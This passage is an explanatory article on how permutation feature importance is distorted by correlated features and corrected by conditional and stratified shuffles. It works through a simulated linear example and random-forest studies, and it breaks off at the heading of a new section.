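# How permutation feature importance is corrected for correlated features

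## Permutation importance and the example used throughout

Permutation feature importance scores how much each input of a predictive model contributes to the accuracy of its predictions. An analyst takes a trained model, shuffles the values of one input among all the cases, and records how much worse the predictions become. The score is higher the more the predictions worsen, and zero if they don't worsen at all. The method takes little computation and works on any kind of model, and people who have never trained a model can understand it.

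Permutation importance is also easy to misread when the inputs are correlated, as they usually are outside designed experiments. A correlated input can score too high or too low, and its score can depend on predictions for cases that could not exist. Statisticians have proposed corrections since at least 2008. Some shuffle an input only among similar cases, some score correlated inputs as a group, some transform the inputs to remove the correlation, and some calculate the score the inputs would have if they were independent. These corrections often give different numbers for the same data, partly because of estimation error but mostly because they estimate different things.

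### The procedure

A predictive model is a function f that takes the values of input variables, called features (X1, X2 and so on), and returns a prediction of an outcome Y. For example, a model might predict a house's price from its floor area, number of rooms and neighbourhood. Training means choosing f so that its predictions fit a set of cases with known outcomes. A loss function measures how wrong each prediction is. For numerical outcomes, the usual loss is the squared error, (Y − f(X))², which nearly everything below uses. For categories, the simplest loss counts wrong predictions.

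Average loss on the training cases makes a model look more accurate than it is, because a flexible model can partly memorise those cases. Analysts therefore keep some cases out of training and measure the loss on these held-out data.

The statistician Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, introduced permutation importance for one particular kind of model. In its general form the recipe for feature j goes like this:

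1. Compute the model's average loss on the held-out cases.
2. Shuffle the values of feature j across those cases. Leave every other feature, and the outcome, where it was.
3. Run the altered cases through the same model, without retraining it, and compute the average loss again.
4. Subtract the first average from the second.

As a formula, with n held-out cases and L for the loss:

importance of feature j = (1/n) · Σ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

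A single shuffle can give an unusually high or low result by chance, so in practice people repeat steps 2 to 4 and average the results. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, note that some analysts use the training cases instead of held-out ones. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) applies the held-out version, shuffling one property of the recorded light flashes at a time across test events and reporting the drop in performance.

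The model stays fixed when a feature is shuffled, so the score describes how this model uses the feature, not how well a new model could predict without it. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) prefers the term "model reliance" for this reason. Removing the feature and refitting is a different method, called leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO). Shuffling feature j breaks its link with the outcome, as intended, but it also breaks its links with all the other features, as Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013) point out in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*. This side effect causes the trouble with correlated features.

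### Random forests and out-of-bag cases

Breiman's version applied to random forests, and several of the remedies still do. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions about single features ("is the floor area above 80 square metres?") until each case lands in a small cell, or leaf. The tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in that leaf. A random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of such trees, or takes the most common prediction if the outcome is a category.

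The trees differ because each is trained on its own bootstrap sample, a random draw with replacement from the training cases, and because each question in a tree can use only a small random selection of the features. A feature that merely resembles a strong one will therefore sometimes be picked when the strong one is not in the selection.

Drawing with replacement leaves about a third of the cases out of each tree's sample. These are that tree's out-of-bag cases. Because the tree was not trained on them, they can serve as its held-out data, and no separate test set is needed.

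There is more than one way to combine out-of-bag cases with shuffling, and the differences are less innocent than they look. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, went through the code of the main software packages and found three definitions in wide use under one name. The Python library scikit-learn computes the score of the whole forest on a separate test set. The R package ranger computes the rise in error for each tree on its own out-of-bag cases and then averages over trees. A third version, available in the R package randomForestSRC, first averages the out-of-bag predictions of the trees and only then computes the error. (Breiman's text actually reads more like the third, since it pools the trees' votes before counting mistakes, although Bénard and colleagues attach Breiman's name to the second.)

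### Dependence, and two kinds of distribution

Two features are dependent if knowing the value of one changes what to expect of the other. Correlation is the linear form of dependence, in which one feature tends to rise or fall in proportion as the other rises. Features can be dependent without being correlated. Suppose X1 is symmetric around zero and X2 equals three times the square of X1 plus noise. Their correlation is zero because high values of X2 occur with both strongly positive and strongly negative values of X1, but knowing X2 still helps predict how far X1 is from zero. A remedy that removes only correlation leaves this kind of dependence in place.

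Floor area and number of rooms are dependent features. The marginal distribution of the number of rooms is the spread of room counts over all homes on the market. The conditional distribution given floor area is the spread among homes of a particular size. Flats of 40 square metres, for example, mostly have one or two rooms and never have nine.

Shuffling the room counts draws them from their marginal distribution, so the plain score is also called marginal permutation importance. Eventually a shuffle will assign nine rooms to the 40-square-metre flat, and predicting its price will require extrapolation because the training data contain no such flat. Conditional permutation importance draws the replacement from the conditional distribution instead, so the small flat gets a room count that occurs in small flats. The dependence is even tighter in the telescope data, because analysts calculate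 one feature, the density of the light, directly from the size, width and length of the image, which are also features.

### Two aims under one word

Breiman encountered the ambiguity of "importance" in the first paper on permutation importance. In a forest of 1,000 trees trained on a diabetes data set with 768 cases and eight features, feature 2 had by far the highest permutation score, followed by features 8 and 6. Breiman then trained forests on selected features only. The forest with feature 2 alone got 29.7% of cases wrong, compared with 23.1% for the forest with all eight. Adding feature 8 to feature 2 lowered the error only to 29.4%, while adding feature 6 instead lowered it to 26.4%. Breiman attributed this to feature 8 carrying some of the same information as feature 2.

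Whether feature 8 is important depends on what the ranking is for. Someone deciding which measurements to pay for wants features that add something beyond the rest, and feature 8 adds next to nothing once feature 2 is included. Someone trying to understand the disease may want to know every measurement that carries predictive signal, even if other measurements share it, so their list should include feature 8. Bénard and colleagues illustrate the conflict with two influential, strongly correlated features, where the first aim means discarding one and the second means keeping both.

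Researchers disagree about which aim should be called importance. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (2008) argues that the first suits most applications, and gives hospitals as an example. Hospitals with more surgical complications have higher mortality, but the association disappears among patients who were equally ill to begin with, so the complication rate adds little once severity of illness is known. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, go further and take as an axiom that a feature should score zero exactly when it provides no information about the outcome beyond the other features. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, defend the second aim for interpreting models. In one of their examples, genes switch on together, and a biologist wants to see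 the whole group that carries the signal, not one arbitrary representative.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues concede that whether correlation "distorts" a score depends on the objective. Rooms and floor area carry overlapping information, so a measure of unique contributions should give both lower scores, while a measure of predictive usefulness should not. That seems right, and it means we can't say whether a correction has worked until we know which aim it was for.

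### The running example

Du and colleagues use a simulated case that is simple enough to work out by hand. There are ten features, all Gaussian (following the bell curve) with mean zero and variance one. X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.8, and the other eight are independent of everything. The outcome is

Y = 5·X1 + noise

where the noise is independent of the features and has variance one. The variance of Y is therefore 26, of which 25 is signal and 1 is noise that no model can predict. X2 does not appear in the equation. It is related to Y only because it is related to X1.

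Take the correct model, f = 5·X1. Its average squared error is the variance of the noise, which is 1. Now replace X1 by a shuffled value X1′, which has the same distribution but nothing to do with the case at hand. The average squared error becomes

E[(5·X1 + noise − 5·X1′)²] = 25 · E[(X1 − X1′)²] + 1 = 25 · 2 + 1 = 51

so the score of X1 is 51 − 1 = 50. The 2 in the middle arises because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of a single draw. Halving the score removes it and gives 25, which is the whole variance of the signal. All scores for this example below are halved in the same way unless the text says otherwise.

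For X2 the arithmetic is shorter. The correct model does not use X2, shuffling it changes no prediction, and the score is 0.

Four invented cases show the mechanics for X1:

| Y | X1 | Prediction | Squared error | Shuffled X1 | New prediction | New squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.25 | −0.4 | −2.0 | 56.25 |
| −2.5 | −0.4 | −2.0 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 12.25 |
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.2 | −6.0 | 64.00 |
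| −7.0 | −1.2 | −6.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 144.00 |

The average error rises from about 0.6 to about 69.1, which gives a halved score of roughly 34. With only four cases, one should not expect the score to equal 25.

The calculation did not use the correlation of 0.8. Gregorutti and colleagues proved more generally that, for a linear model with Gaussian features, the unhalved score is twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, so correlation matters only if it affects the coefficients. Hooker and Mentch give the same formula for linear models fitted by least squares. With 2,000 training cases, the fitted coefficients of X1 and X2 would typically be off by about 0.04, so the scores would stay very close to 25 and 0.

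Scores can still differ between software packages by a factor of two. The randomForestSRC version that averages predictions before computing the error shuffles X1 separately for each tree, so over many trees the shuffled values average out to the mean of X1, which is zero. The error then rises from 1 to 26 instead of 51, so the score is 25 without halving.

X2's score of zero follows from a general result. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that, when the noise is independent of the features, the best possible model ignores any feature that adds nothing beyond the others, so that feature's marginal permutation score must be zero. This is hard to reconcile with the reading in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, where a positive score can mean merely that a feature depends on other features. X2 depends on both X1 and Y, yet its score is zero. The older reading can still hold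 in practice, because nobody has the correct model and a forest trained on these data will use X2 for some of its splits.

Even with the correct model, scores of 25 for X1 and 0 for X2 do not settle which feature is important. X2 is a good predictor on its own, since a model given only X2 would predict 4·X2 and capture 16 of the 25 units of signal. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls this quantity "marginal importance", which is different from marginal permutation importance. If the goal is to find where the signal appears, as it is for Du and colleagues, the 0 misses the signal in X2. If the goal is to measure what each feature adds beyond the rest, the 0 is correct but the 25 is too high, because X2 could replace much of X1 if X1 were missing. The remedies below are all applied to this pair of features, and most of them change at least one of the two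 scores.

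## How correlation distorts permutation scores

The correct model gives X1 and X2 halved scores of 25 and 0 whatever the correlation between them. But analysts usually score a model fitted to data, and correlation affects the fit in several ways. The model may predict badly for combinations of values that never occurred in training. If it consists of trees, some of them will split on a feature that is merely correlated with the one that matters. And when several features carry the same information, the model may rely partly on each of them. The first two effects tend to raise the scores of correlated features, whereas the third lowers them, which helps explain why researchers have reported both increases and decreases.

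### Predictions where there are no data

Permuting one of several correlated features can create unrealistic combinations, such as a small flat with nine rooms, and the model must extrapolate to make predictions for them. Hooker and Mentch, who give the example of a medical model making predictions for pregnant men, argue that this extrapolation accounts for much of the odd behaviour that earlier simulation studies found but did not explain.

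Their own simulation has ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome

Y = X1 + X2 + X3 + X4 + X5 + 0·X6 + 0.5·X7 + 0.8·X8 + 1.2·X9 + 1.5·X10 + noise

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. All features are independent except X1 and X2, which a Gaussian copula links. (A copula gives variables a chosen dependence while each keeps its own distribution.) Hooker and Mentch set the copula's correlation to either 0 or 0.9, generated 2,000 cases, and fitted a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression. They repeated this 50 times and recorded how each model's permutation scores ranked the features.

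A uniformly distributed feature has variance 1/12, so under the correct model X1 to X5 should each have a halved score of about 0.083. They should rank below X9, at 0.12, and X10, at about 0.19. All three kinds of model reproduced this order when the features were independent. When the correlation was 0.9, the linear regression still did, but the forests and neural networks ranked X1 and X2 above X3, X4 and X5, although all five have the same coefficient. They also often ranked X1 and X2 above X9, which has a larger coefficient.

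More data only partly corrected the distortion. Hooker and Mentch varied the number of cases from 100 to 5,000 in a variant where X1 and X2 had coefficients of 0.8. The pair should have tied with X8 for an average rank of 4, counting from the least important. With weak correlation, the pair ranked too high only in small samples. Under strong correlation, its rank came down as the sample grew but never fell below 5.

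Linear regression avoids this distortion because its fitted surface is flat. By the formula given earlier, its score for a feature depends only on that feature's fitted coefficient and variance. A flat surface that fits well where there are data continues in the same direction where there are none, so its predictions there are also good if the true relationship is also linear.

Trees have no such direction to continue in. Hooker and Mentch show this with two features, again correlated at 0.9, and an outcome equal to X1 plus a little noise. Nearly all the training cases lie near the diagonal, where X1 and X2 are similar. Suppose a case has both values at 0.9 and the shuffle changes its X2 to 0.1. X2 is irrelevant, so the prediction should stay at 0.9, but the altered case sits in an empty corner of the square. Every leaf of a tree is a rectangle that contains training cases, so the leaf covering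 this corner must stretch back to the diagonal. If it stretches upwards, its training cases have X1 near 0.9, and the tree still predicts about 0.9. If it stretches sideways, it takes in cases where both features are near 0.1, and the tree predicts about 0.1. If a quarter of the trees have the sideways kind of leaf, the forest's prediction drops from 0.9 to 0.7, and this added error gives X2 a positive score.

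Both kinds of leaf predict well along the diagonal, where real cases occur. Held-out accuracy therefore can't show which kind a forest has, and an accurate forest may still have a badly inflated score for X2.

This explains why an irrelevant feature gains importance, but not why X1 and X2 both do in the ten-feature simulation. Hooker and Mentch offer an additional reason for that result. Two correlated features with the same effect produce a stronger joint signal, so the trees split on them more often. A forest's predictions usually flatten near the ends of a feature's range because a leaf at the edge averages over cases further in. The extra splits reduce this flattening. The neural networks' scores were distorted for a different reason. Across 100 networks trained on data from the two-feature example, the predictions varied far more in the empty corners than near the diagonal, and this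 variation alone raises the error after a shuffle.

Hooker and Mentch revised the paper with Zhou as third author and published it in 2021 as *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) reran the simulation from that version, with the same coefficients and 2,000 cases, and confirmed the result for the random forest but not for the neural network. The scores of X1 and X2 rose for the forest but stayed close to their values under independence for the network. The difference may be due to how well the networks fitted. Those of Borgonovo and colleagues had an average squared error of about 0.01 on new data, which is the variance of the noise, so they had practically recovered the true linear function. The forest's error was 0.12. Flexibility seems to distort the scores when it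 leads a model to learn something other than the true function, which doesn't happen with a well-fitted network on an easy problem.

Correlation can also distort the scores of regression models. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with products of pairs of features to the Boston housing data, which cover 506 areas and 13 features. It fitted better than their forest or their network, explaining about 92% of the variance in test data. The share of land zoned for large lots received an unhalved score of about 220. Shuffling all 13 features together, so that each area gets the prediction for another randomly chosen area, would raise the squared error by only about 155. Shuffling one feature can only do more damage than this if the model makes wild predictions for the new combinations. When the researchers allowed only plausible replacement values, the score fell to 0.72. Their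 forest was affected much less, probably because a forest averages observed prices and so can't predict one outside their range.

### Which features the trees split on

The sideways leaves in the two-feature example exist only because some trees split on X2, which has no effect on the outcome. Such splits are likely in a forest because each split is chosen from a random subset of features that sometimes excludes X1. Most software calls the size of this subset mtry.

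In the running example, the correlation with Y is 0.98 for X1, 0.78 for X2 and zero for the other eight features. With enough data, a tree will split first on X1 whenever X1 is among the randomly selected candidates, and on X2 whenever X2 is a candidate and X1 is not. If mtry is 3, the first split is on X1 in 30% of trees and on X2 in about 23%. If mtry is 1, each figure is 10%, because there is only one candidate. If mtry is 10, every tree splits first on X1.

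*Conditional variable importance for random forests* reports a larger simulation of this with twelve Gaussian features, each with variance one. The first four have pairwise correlations of 0.9, and the rest are independent. X5 to X8 have the same coefficients as X1 to X4 except for the sign, which allows a fair comparison between correlated and uncorrelated features. The correlations with the outcome in the last column come from Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), who repeated the simulation in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*.

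| Features | Coefficient | In the correlated group | Correlation with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 | 5 | yes | 0.82 |
| X3 | 2 | yes | 0.80 |
| X4 | 0 | yes | 0.78 |
| X5, X6 | −5 | no | −0.36 |
| X7 | −2 | no | −0.15 |
| X8 to X12 | 0 | no | 0 |

X4 has a coefficient of zero in the true model, but a model that used X4 alone would give it a coefficient of 0.9 · (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8, more than twice any coefficient in the true model. The first split of a tree considers each feature alone, so X4 looks like a better choice than X5 or X6. When mtry was above 1, the trees in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* made their first splits on X3 and X4 less often than on X1 and X2, but more often than on X5 and X6. This advantage shrinks further down a tree, because once a branch has split on X1, its cases have similar values of X1, and X4 adds little. Over all splits, X3 and X4 lost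 most of this advantage, though the trees still used them more than X7 and X8, their uncorrelated counterparts.

Nicodemus and Malley had reported that forests favour *uncorrelated* features, the reverse of the 2008 finding. To settle the disagreement, Nicodemus and colleagues repeated the simulation with 2,000 cases and 500 repetitions, and found both patterns. Correlated features had the advantage in first splits. Over all splits, the uncorrelated X5 and X6 came out slightly ahead when mtry was above 1, because X1 to X4 can substitute for each other while X5 and X6 have no substitutes. Nicodemus and colleagues attribute the remaining difference from the 2008 results to settings that control how deep the trees grow. When they set all coefficients to zero, the correlated features lost their advantage even in first splits. So forests favour features that look predictive alone, including weak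 features correlated with strong ones, rather than correlated features as such.

Even a small shift in reliance between correlated features can change their scores noticeably. Suppose a forest trained on the running example behaves like 4·X1 + X2 instead of 5·X1. Its average squared error is 1.4, not much above the minimum of 1, but the halved score of X1 falls from 25 to 16.8, and that of X2 rises from 0 to 0.8. These scores accurately reflect the model's slight reliance on X2. Bad extrapolation plays no part, because the model is linear, like the correct one.

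A feature's permutation score depends on how high in the trees it is used, as well as how often. Splits near the top of a tree affect the predictions for many cases, so shuffling a feature used there does more damage. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* found that the scores of correlated features were most inflated at small values of mtry, when these features often reach the top because stronger ones are not among the candidates for the split. Nicodemus and colleagues also found that the scores moved towards the pattern of the coefficients as mtry rose from 1 to 8. However, raising mtry makes the scores vary more from sample to sample and may make the forest predict less well.

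Nicodemus and colleagues also advise against a version of the score, offered by some packages, that divides the average rise in error by its standard error across trees. In their simulations, this score grew with the number of trees. It ranked X5 and X6 highest only because the trees used them more often, which made their standard errors smaller. It also gave correlated features higher values than uncorrelated ones even when no feature had any effect, a bias that was almost absent from the undivided score.

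### Sharing weight among correlated features

In the 4·X1 + X2 model, X1 lost more importance than X2 gained. The losses become severe with more correlated features, and Gregorutti and colleagues calculated their size for a simple case. It has p Gaussian features with variance one, where every pair has the same correlation c and every feature has the same covariance t with the outcome. They assume the model is the best possible one, which is linear here.

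The features are interchangeable, so they all have the same coefficient, a. The covariance of any one feature with the prediction must equal its covariance with the outcome. Its own term contributes a, and each of the other p − 1 terms contributes a·c, which gives

a + (p − 1)·a·c = t, and therefore a = t / (1 − c + p·c)

The unhalved score of a feature in such a model is twice the squared coefficient, so

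score of each feature = 2 · (t / (1 − c + p·c))²

When c is positive, the denominator grows with the number of features, p, so each score shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/p². The table shows halved scores, as before, for t = 0.7, c = 0.5 and an outcome with variance one.

| Number of features | Coefficient of each | Halved score of each | Sum of halved scores | Variance explained by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
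| 1 | 0.700 | 0.490 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.467 | 0.218 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.233 | 0.054 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.127 | 0.016 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| 62 | 0.022 | 0.0005 | 0.03 | 0.96 |

With 62 features, the model explains nearly all of the variance, but anyone reading the scores would conclude that none of the features matters. Gregorutti and colleagues checked the formula against forests of 1,000 trees, using the same values of t and c and between 2 and 62 features. The forests' scores, averaged over repeated simulations, followed the curve.

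Dilution can also reverse rankings. In another example from Gregorutti and colleagues, two features have a correlation of 0.9 and each has a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome, while four independent features each have a covariance of 0.6. Each correlated feature is the better predictor on its own, but its score is (0.7/1.9)² ≈ 0.14, against 0.36 for each independent feature. An analyst who discarded the two lowest-scoring features would lose both of the best predictors. Gregorutti and colleagues recommend discarding one feature at a time and recalculating the scores after each removal. Once one of the correlated features is removed, the other's score rises to 0.49, the highest in the ranking. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) calls the same problem "masking" and likewise removes the correlated features before scoring the feature of interest.

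Negative correlation raises the scores instead. With two features, t = 0.4 and c = −0.5, each coefficient is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and each halved score is 0.64, four times what it would be without correlation. The two features' effects on the outcome partly cancel, so neither feature appears strongly related to the outcome on its own. The model therefore has large coefficients on both, and shuffling either feature removes the cancellation.

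Exact copies are the extreme case of correlation. Suppose the data for the running example contain X1 twice, say once in metres and once in feet, both rescaled to variance one. A model that treats the two columns alike gives each a coefficient of 2.5. Shuffling one column changes the predictions by 2.5 times the difference between its old and new values, so its halved score is 2.5² = 6.25. Shuffling both columns together, so that they still match, gives a halved score of 25. The separate scores add up to only 12.5, so half of the signal appears to be missing.

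The score of 6.25 is only one possible answer. Any two coefficients that add up to 5 produce the same prediction for every real case, because the two columns are always equal. Coefficients of 5 and 0 give scores of 25 and 0, while coefficients of 10 and −5 give 100 and 25. No data could show that one of these models is better than another, so the coefficients depend on the fitting algorithm. The scores differ only because shuffling one column creates cases in which a length in metres does not match the same length in feet. Dilution and extrapolation are hard to separate here and, to a lesser degree, when features are nearly copies.

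### Why correlation seems both to raise and to lower scores

Hooker and Mentch find that correlation raises permutation scores, while Gregorutti and colleagues prove that it lowers them. Both are right because they hold different things fixed as correlation increases.

Hooker and Mentch's simulation keeps the features' coefficients fixed as their correlation c changes. If two features each have variance 1 and coefficient 1, the covariance of either one with the outcome is 1 + c, because it is correlated with the other feature, which also affects the outcome. This covariance grows from 1 to 1.9 as c rises from 0 to 0.9. With p = 2 and t = 1 + c, the formula of Gregorutti and colleagues gives a halved score of ((1 + c)/(1 + c))² = 1 at every correlation. The correct model's score therefore doesn't change with correlation, and any rise above 1 must come from the fitted model, through bad extrapolation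 or extra splits on the correlated pair.

Gregorutti and colleagues instead fix each feature's covariance with the outcome. If it stays at 1 while the correlation between the two features rises from 0 to 0.9, the coefficients must fall from 1 to about 0.53, and the halved scores fall from 1 to about 0.28. The features' joint effect also weakens, and the variance they explain together falls from 2 to 1.05. With fixed coefficients, that variance grows from 2 to 3.8.

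An analyst with one data set can't vary the correlation, so they can call a score "inflated" or "diluted" only relative to some standard. A score may be too high for the feature's coefficient and at the same time too low for its association with the outcome. X4 in the twelve-feature simulation is an example, with a coefficient of zero and a correlation of 0.78 with the outcome. Nicodemus and colleagues describe a feature's forest score as lying between what a regression on that feature alone would suggest and what a regression on all the features would suggest.

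They also doubt that the higher scores of correlated features are always a bias. Genetic markers, for instance, are often correlated because they sit close together on a chromosome, and a cluster of raised scores can help locate the variant that causes a disease. But a score that relies on bad extrapolation to impossible cases measures neither the coefficient nor the association.

### A test for harmful extrapolation

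Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a way to check whether extrapolation has affected the scores of a random forest, so that analysts need more expensive methods only where the cheap score is suspect. It relies on the fact that a tree's prediction for a case depends only on the training cases in the same leaf. If those cases resemble the one being predicted, the tree is on familiar ground. If they are far away, it is extrapolating. The procedure goes as follows:

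1. Add a column of random numbers to the data and train the forest. This baseline feature is independent of everything, so shuffling it can't create unusual combinations.
2. Shuffle one feature. For each altered case, find the training cases that share its leaf in each tree, and compute the average distance to them over all trees.
3. Do the same after shuffling the baseline feature instead.
4. For each case, subtract the baseline distance from the feature's distance, and average these differences.
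5. Swap the two distances at random within each case, recompute the average, and repeat many times. The p-value is the proportion of these averages that are more extreme than the original one.

A small p-value means that shuffling the feature moved cases further from their leaf-mates than shuffling pure noise did.

Foote and Krizanc first tried the test on 500 simulated cases with eight features. All eight had a coefficient of 1, and two had a correlation of 0.75 with each other. The p-values for the correlated pair were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median p-values for the independent features were well above 0.5. In a second simulation, the two dependent features were the sine and cosine of a random angle. Their correlation is zero, so a table of correlations would have missed them, but either one determines the other up to its sign, and the test identified them too.

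The test also gave lower p-values when features were more strongly dependent. In a simulation with one block of three features correlated at 0.75 and another at 0.25, the strongly correlated block had p-values around 0.0001. For the weakly correlated block, the middle half of the p-values ran from roughly 0.3 to 0.7, and the marginal permutation scores were only slightly higher than the conditional ones. In a dataset of 178 Italian wines, used to predict grape variety from 13 measurements, the p-values were lowest for proline, flavonoids, colour intensity and alcohol, the features whose marginal scores exceeded their conditional scores the most.

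That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Foote and Krizanc treat conditional permutation importance as the truth and count any excess over it as inflation. In their first simulation, even the correct model would give each correlated feature a marginal score more than twice its conditional score, because conditional replacement values stay closer to the originals. Part of the gap therefore does not come from extrapolation. A forest may also predict well for a case far from the training data, and a small p-value does not show whether a feature's score is too high or, as with near-copies, too low for the information the feature carries.

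The test also becomes less informative when there are many features, because changing one value hardly affects the distance between two cases that differ in hundreds of others. With 50 to 150 cases and up to 250 features, Foote and Krizanc found that the p-values of dependent features rose steadily with the number of features, and none of the other distance measures they tried prevented this. For gene data, they first condense the features into a few components and test those. In a prostate cancer data set with 630 genes and seven components, the components with the lowest p-values were more strongly correlated with the others, but the results were far from decisive because there were only 34 test cases.

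## Permuting only among similar cases

A shuffle produces impossible cases because any case can receive its new value from any other. Several remedies prevent this by dividing the cases into strata, which are groups with similar values of the other features, and shuffling the feature of interest only within each stratum. The model stays fixed and the replacement values still come from real cases, so the main decision is where to draw the boundaries between strata.

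### Coarse and fine strata

In the running example, the model is 5·X1, and X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.8. Suppose an analyst shuffles X1 separately among the cases where X2 is above zero and those where it is below zero. The halved score is then 25 times the variance of X1 within a stratum. The positive half of a Gaussian variable with variance one has a mean of about 0.798, so X1 averages 0.8 · 0.798 = 0.638 in the upper stratum and −0.638 in the lower one. This difference between the strata accounts for 0.638² = 0.407 of X1's total variance of 1, which gives

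halved score = 25 · (1 − 0.407) ≈ 14.8

The score is 25 without strata and would be 9 if every replacement value suited the case's exact value of X2. A single cut removes almost two thirds of that difference.

More strata bring the score closer to 9, but only if each stratum has enough cases. When a stratum of m cases is shuffled at random, each case gets its own value back with probability 1/m. Such a case adds nothing to the error, so the expected score is multiplied by 1 − 1/m. The table shows both effects for strata of equal size.

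| Number of strata | Halved score of X1, unlimited cases | Cases per stratum, out of 200 | Expected halved score, 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 200 | 24.9 |
| 2 | 14.8 | 100 | 14.7 |
| 4 | 11.2 | 50 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 20 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 10 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 9.0 | 1 | 0 |

Coarse strata leave the score too high and very fine ones make it too low. With ten strata the two errors nearly cancel, but an analyst with real data doesn't know the exact score, so they can't tell when the errors cancel.

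Statisticians face the same trade-off when they test whether two variables are independent given a third. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) analyses tests that shuffle values within bins of the third variable. If that variable has only a few distinct values, shuffling within each value gives a valid test. If it is continuous, no useful test can control false positives without further assumptions, such as that the conditional distributions change smoothly with its value. Even then, the bins must be narrow enough to limit false positives but wide enough to hold the cases needed to reveal a real effect, and sometimes no width guarantees both. A 2026 paper with the same main title explains that smoothness helps because shuffling within a bin replaces the exact conditional distributions with their average over the bin, which does little harm if they are nearly the same.

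### Strata from the forest's own split points

*Conditional variable importance for random forests* proposed a stratified shuffle for forests in 2008. Its strata come from the points at which the trees already split the features, so the analyst doesn't have to build anything new. The score of feature j takes five steps:

1. Choose which other features to condition on.
2. Take one tree and compute its error on its out-of-bag cases.
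3. Collect every point at which this tree splits one of the conditioning features, and cut the whole data space at each of these points. The cuts form a grid.
4. Shuffle feature j among the out-of-bag cases in each cell of the grid, and compute the tree's error again.
5. Subtract the first error from the second, do the same for every other tree, and average the differences.

For instance, if a tree splits X2 at −0.5 and 0.7, and X2 is the only conditioning feature, the grid has three cells. Adding one split on a second conditioning feature would give six cells. The grid extends each split across all the data, whereas in the tree a split applies only to the cases that reach it. This is easier to compute but produces more and smaller cells.

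The most cautious choice in step 1 is to condition on all the other features. The 2008 simulation conditioned only on those whose correlation with feature j was at least 0.2.

The paper justifies the new shuffle by comparing it to a permutation test. In such a test, a shuffle is legitimate if it leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged whenever the null hypothesis is true. With Z standing for the other features, the two kinds of shuffle correspond to different null hypotheses:

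- Marginal permutation: Xj is independent of both Y and Z.
- Conditional permutation: Xj is independent of Y among cases with the same Z.

In the running example, the first hypothesis is false for X2 and the second is true. This matters when the model is slightly wrong. The forest that behaves like 4·X1 + X2 gives X2 a marginal halved score of 0.8, although X2 adds no predictive information beyond X1. If the analyst shuffles X2 only among cases with exactly the same X1, the shuffled data have the same distribution as the original data, so the average error stays the same for any model and X2's score is 0. Shuffling within two coarse strata, with X1 above and below zero, leaves a score of 0.29.

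### What the first simulations found

The 2008 paper applied both shuffles to its twelve-feature simulation, where only X1 to X4 were correlated. Over 500 runs, the marginal shuffle inflated the scores of these four. With the conditional shuffle, X1 and X2 scored about the same as X5 and X6, and the scores of X3 and X4 fell. The conditional scores also varied less from run to run.

Some of the bias remained. X3 and X4 still scored higher than X7 and X8, particularly when mtry was small. The paper suggests this may be because the trees tend to split on X3 and X4.

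Exact conditioning would give X1 a much lower score than X5, even though their coefficients are equal in size. Once the other three correlated features are known, only about 13% of X1's variance is left, so under the correct model its halved score would be about 25 · 0.13 = 3.3, compared with 25 for X5. The paper treats its nearly equal scores for X1 and X5 as a success because they match the coefficients, but such a close match suggests that the strata were too coarse to remove most of the dependence.

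Nicodemus and colleagues got a different pattern when they repeated the simulation. With mtry at 3 or 8, the median conditional scores of X5 and X6 were higher than those of X1 and X2. They describe this as inflation of the uncorrelated features, since it doesn't match the coefficients either. However, the order is right by the standard of exact conditioning. The scores of X5 and X6 also varied a great deal, unlike in 2008, and they suspect that their larger trees caused this. Larger trees have more split points and therefore finer grids, which could also explain the change in order.

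Computing time was also a problem. Nicodemus and colleagues calculated the other scores from 2,000 cases and 5,000 trees, but had to limit the conditional score to 500 cases and 500 trees.

The 2008 paper also tried the method on real data from 310 peptides (short chains of amino acids), where the outcome was whether each peptide binds to a target. Thirteen properties measured at each of eight positions give 104 features, many of them strongly correlated. The forest had 1,000 trees and considered all 104 features at every split. The top few features were the same under both shuffles, but some of those just below them changed rank.

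| Feature | Rank, marginal shuffle | Rank, conditional shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| h2y8 | 8 | 9 |
| flex8 (flexibility at position 8) | 9 | 8 |
| pol3 (polarity at position 3) | 11 | 7 |

The features h2y8 and flex8 are correlated with influential features, including the polarity at position 8, which an earlier analysis had linked to binding. Because pol3 is correlated only with features that matter little, conditioning hardly changed its score, and it moved up the ranking as the other two fell. The paper concludes that pol3 "is really more important" than h2y8 and flex8. The data don't fully support that conclusion, because the true ranking is unknown and the largest change is only four places out of 104. The conditional shuffle did, however, lower the scores of features with influential substitutes in this example.

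### A revised choice of conditioning features

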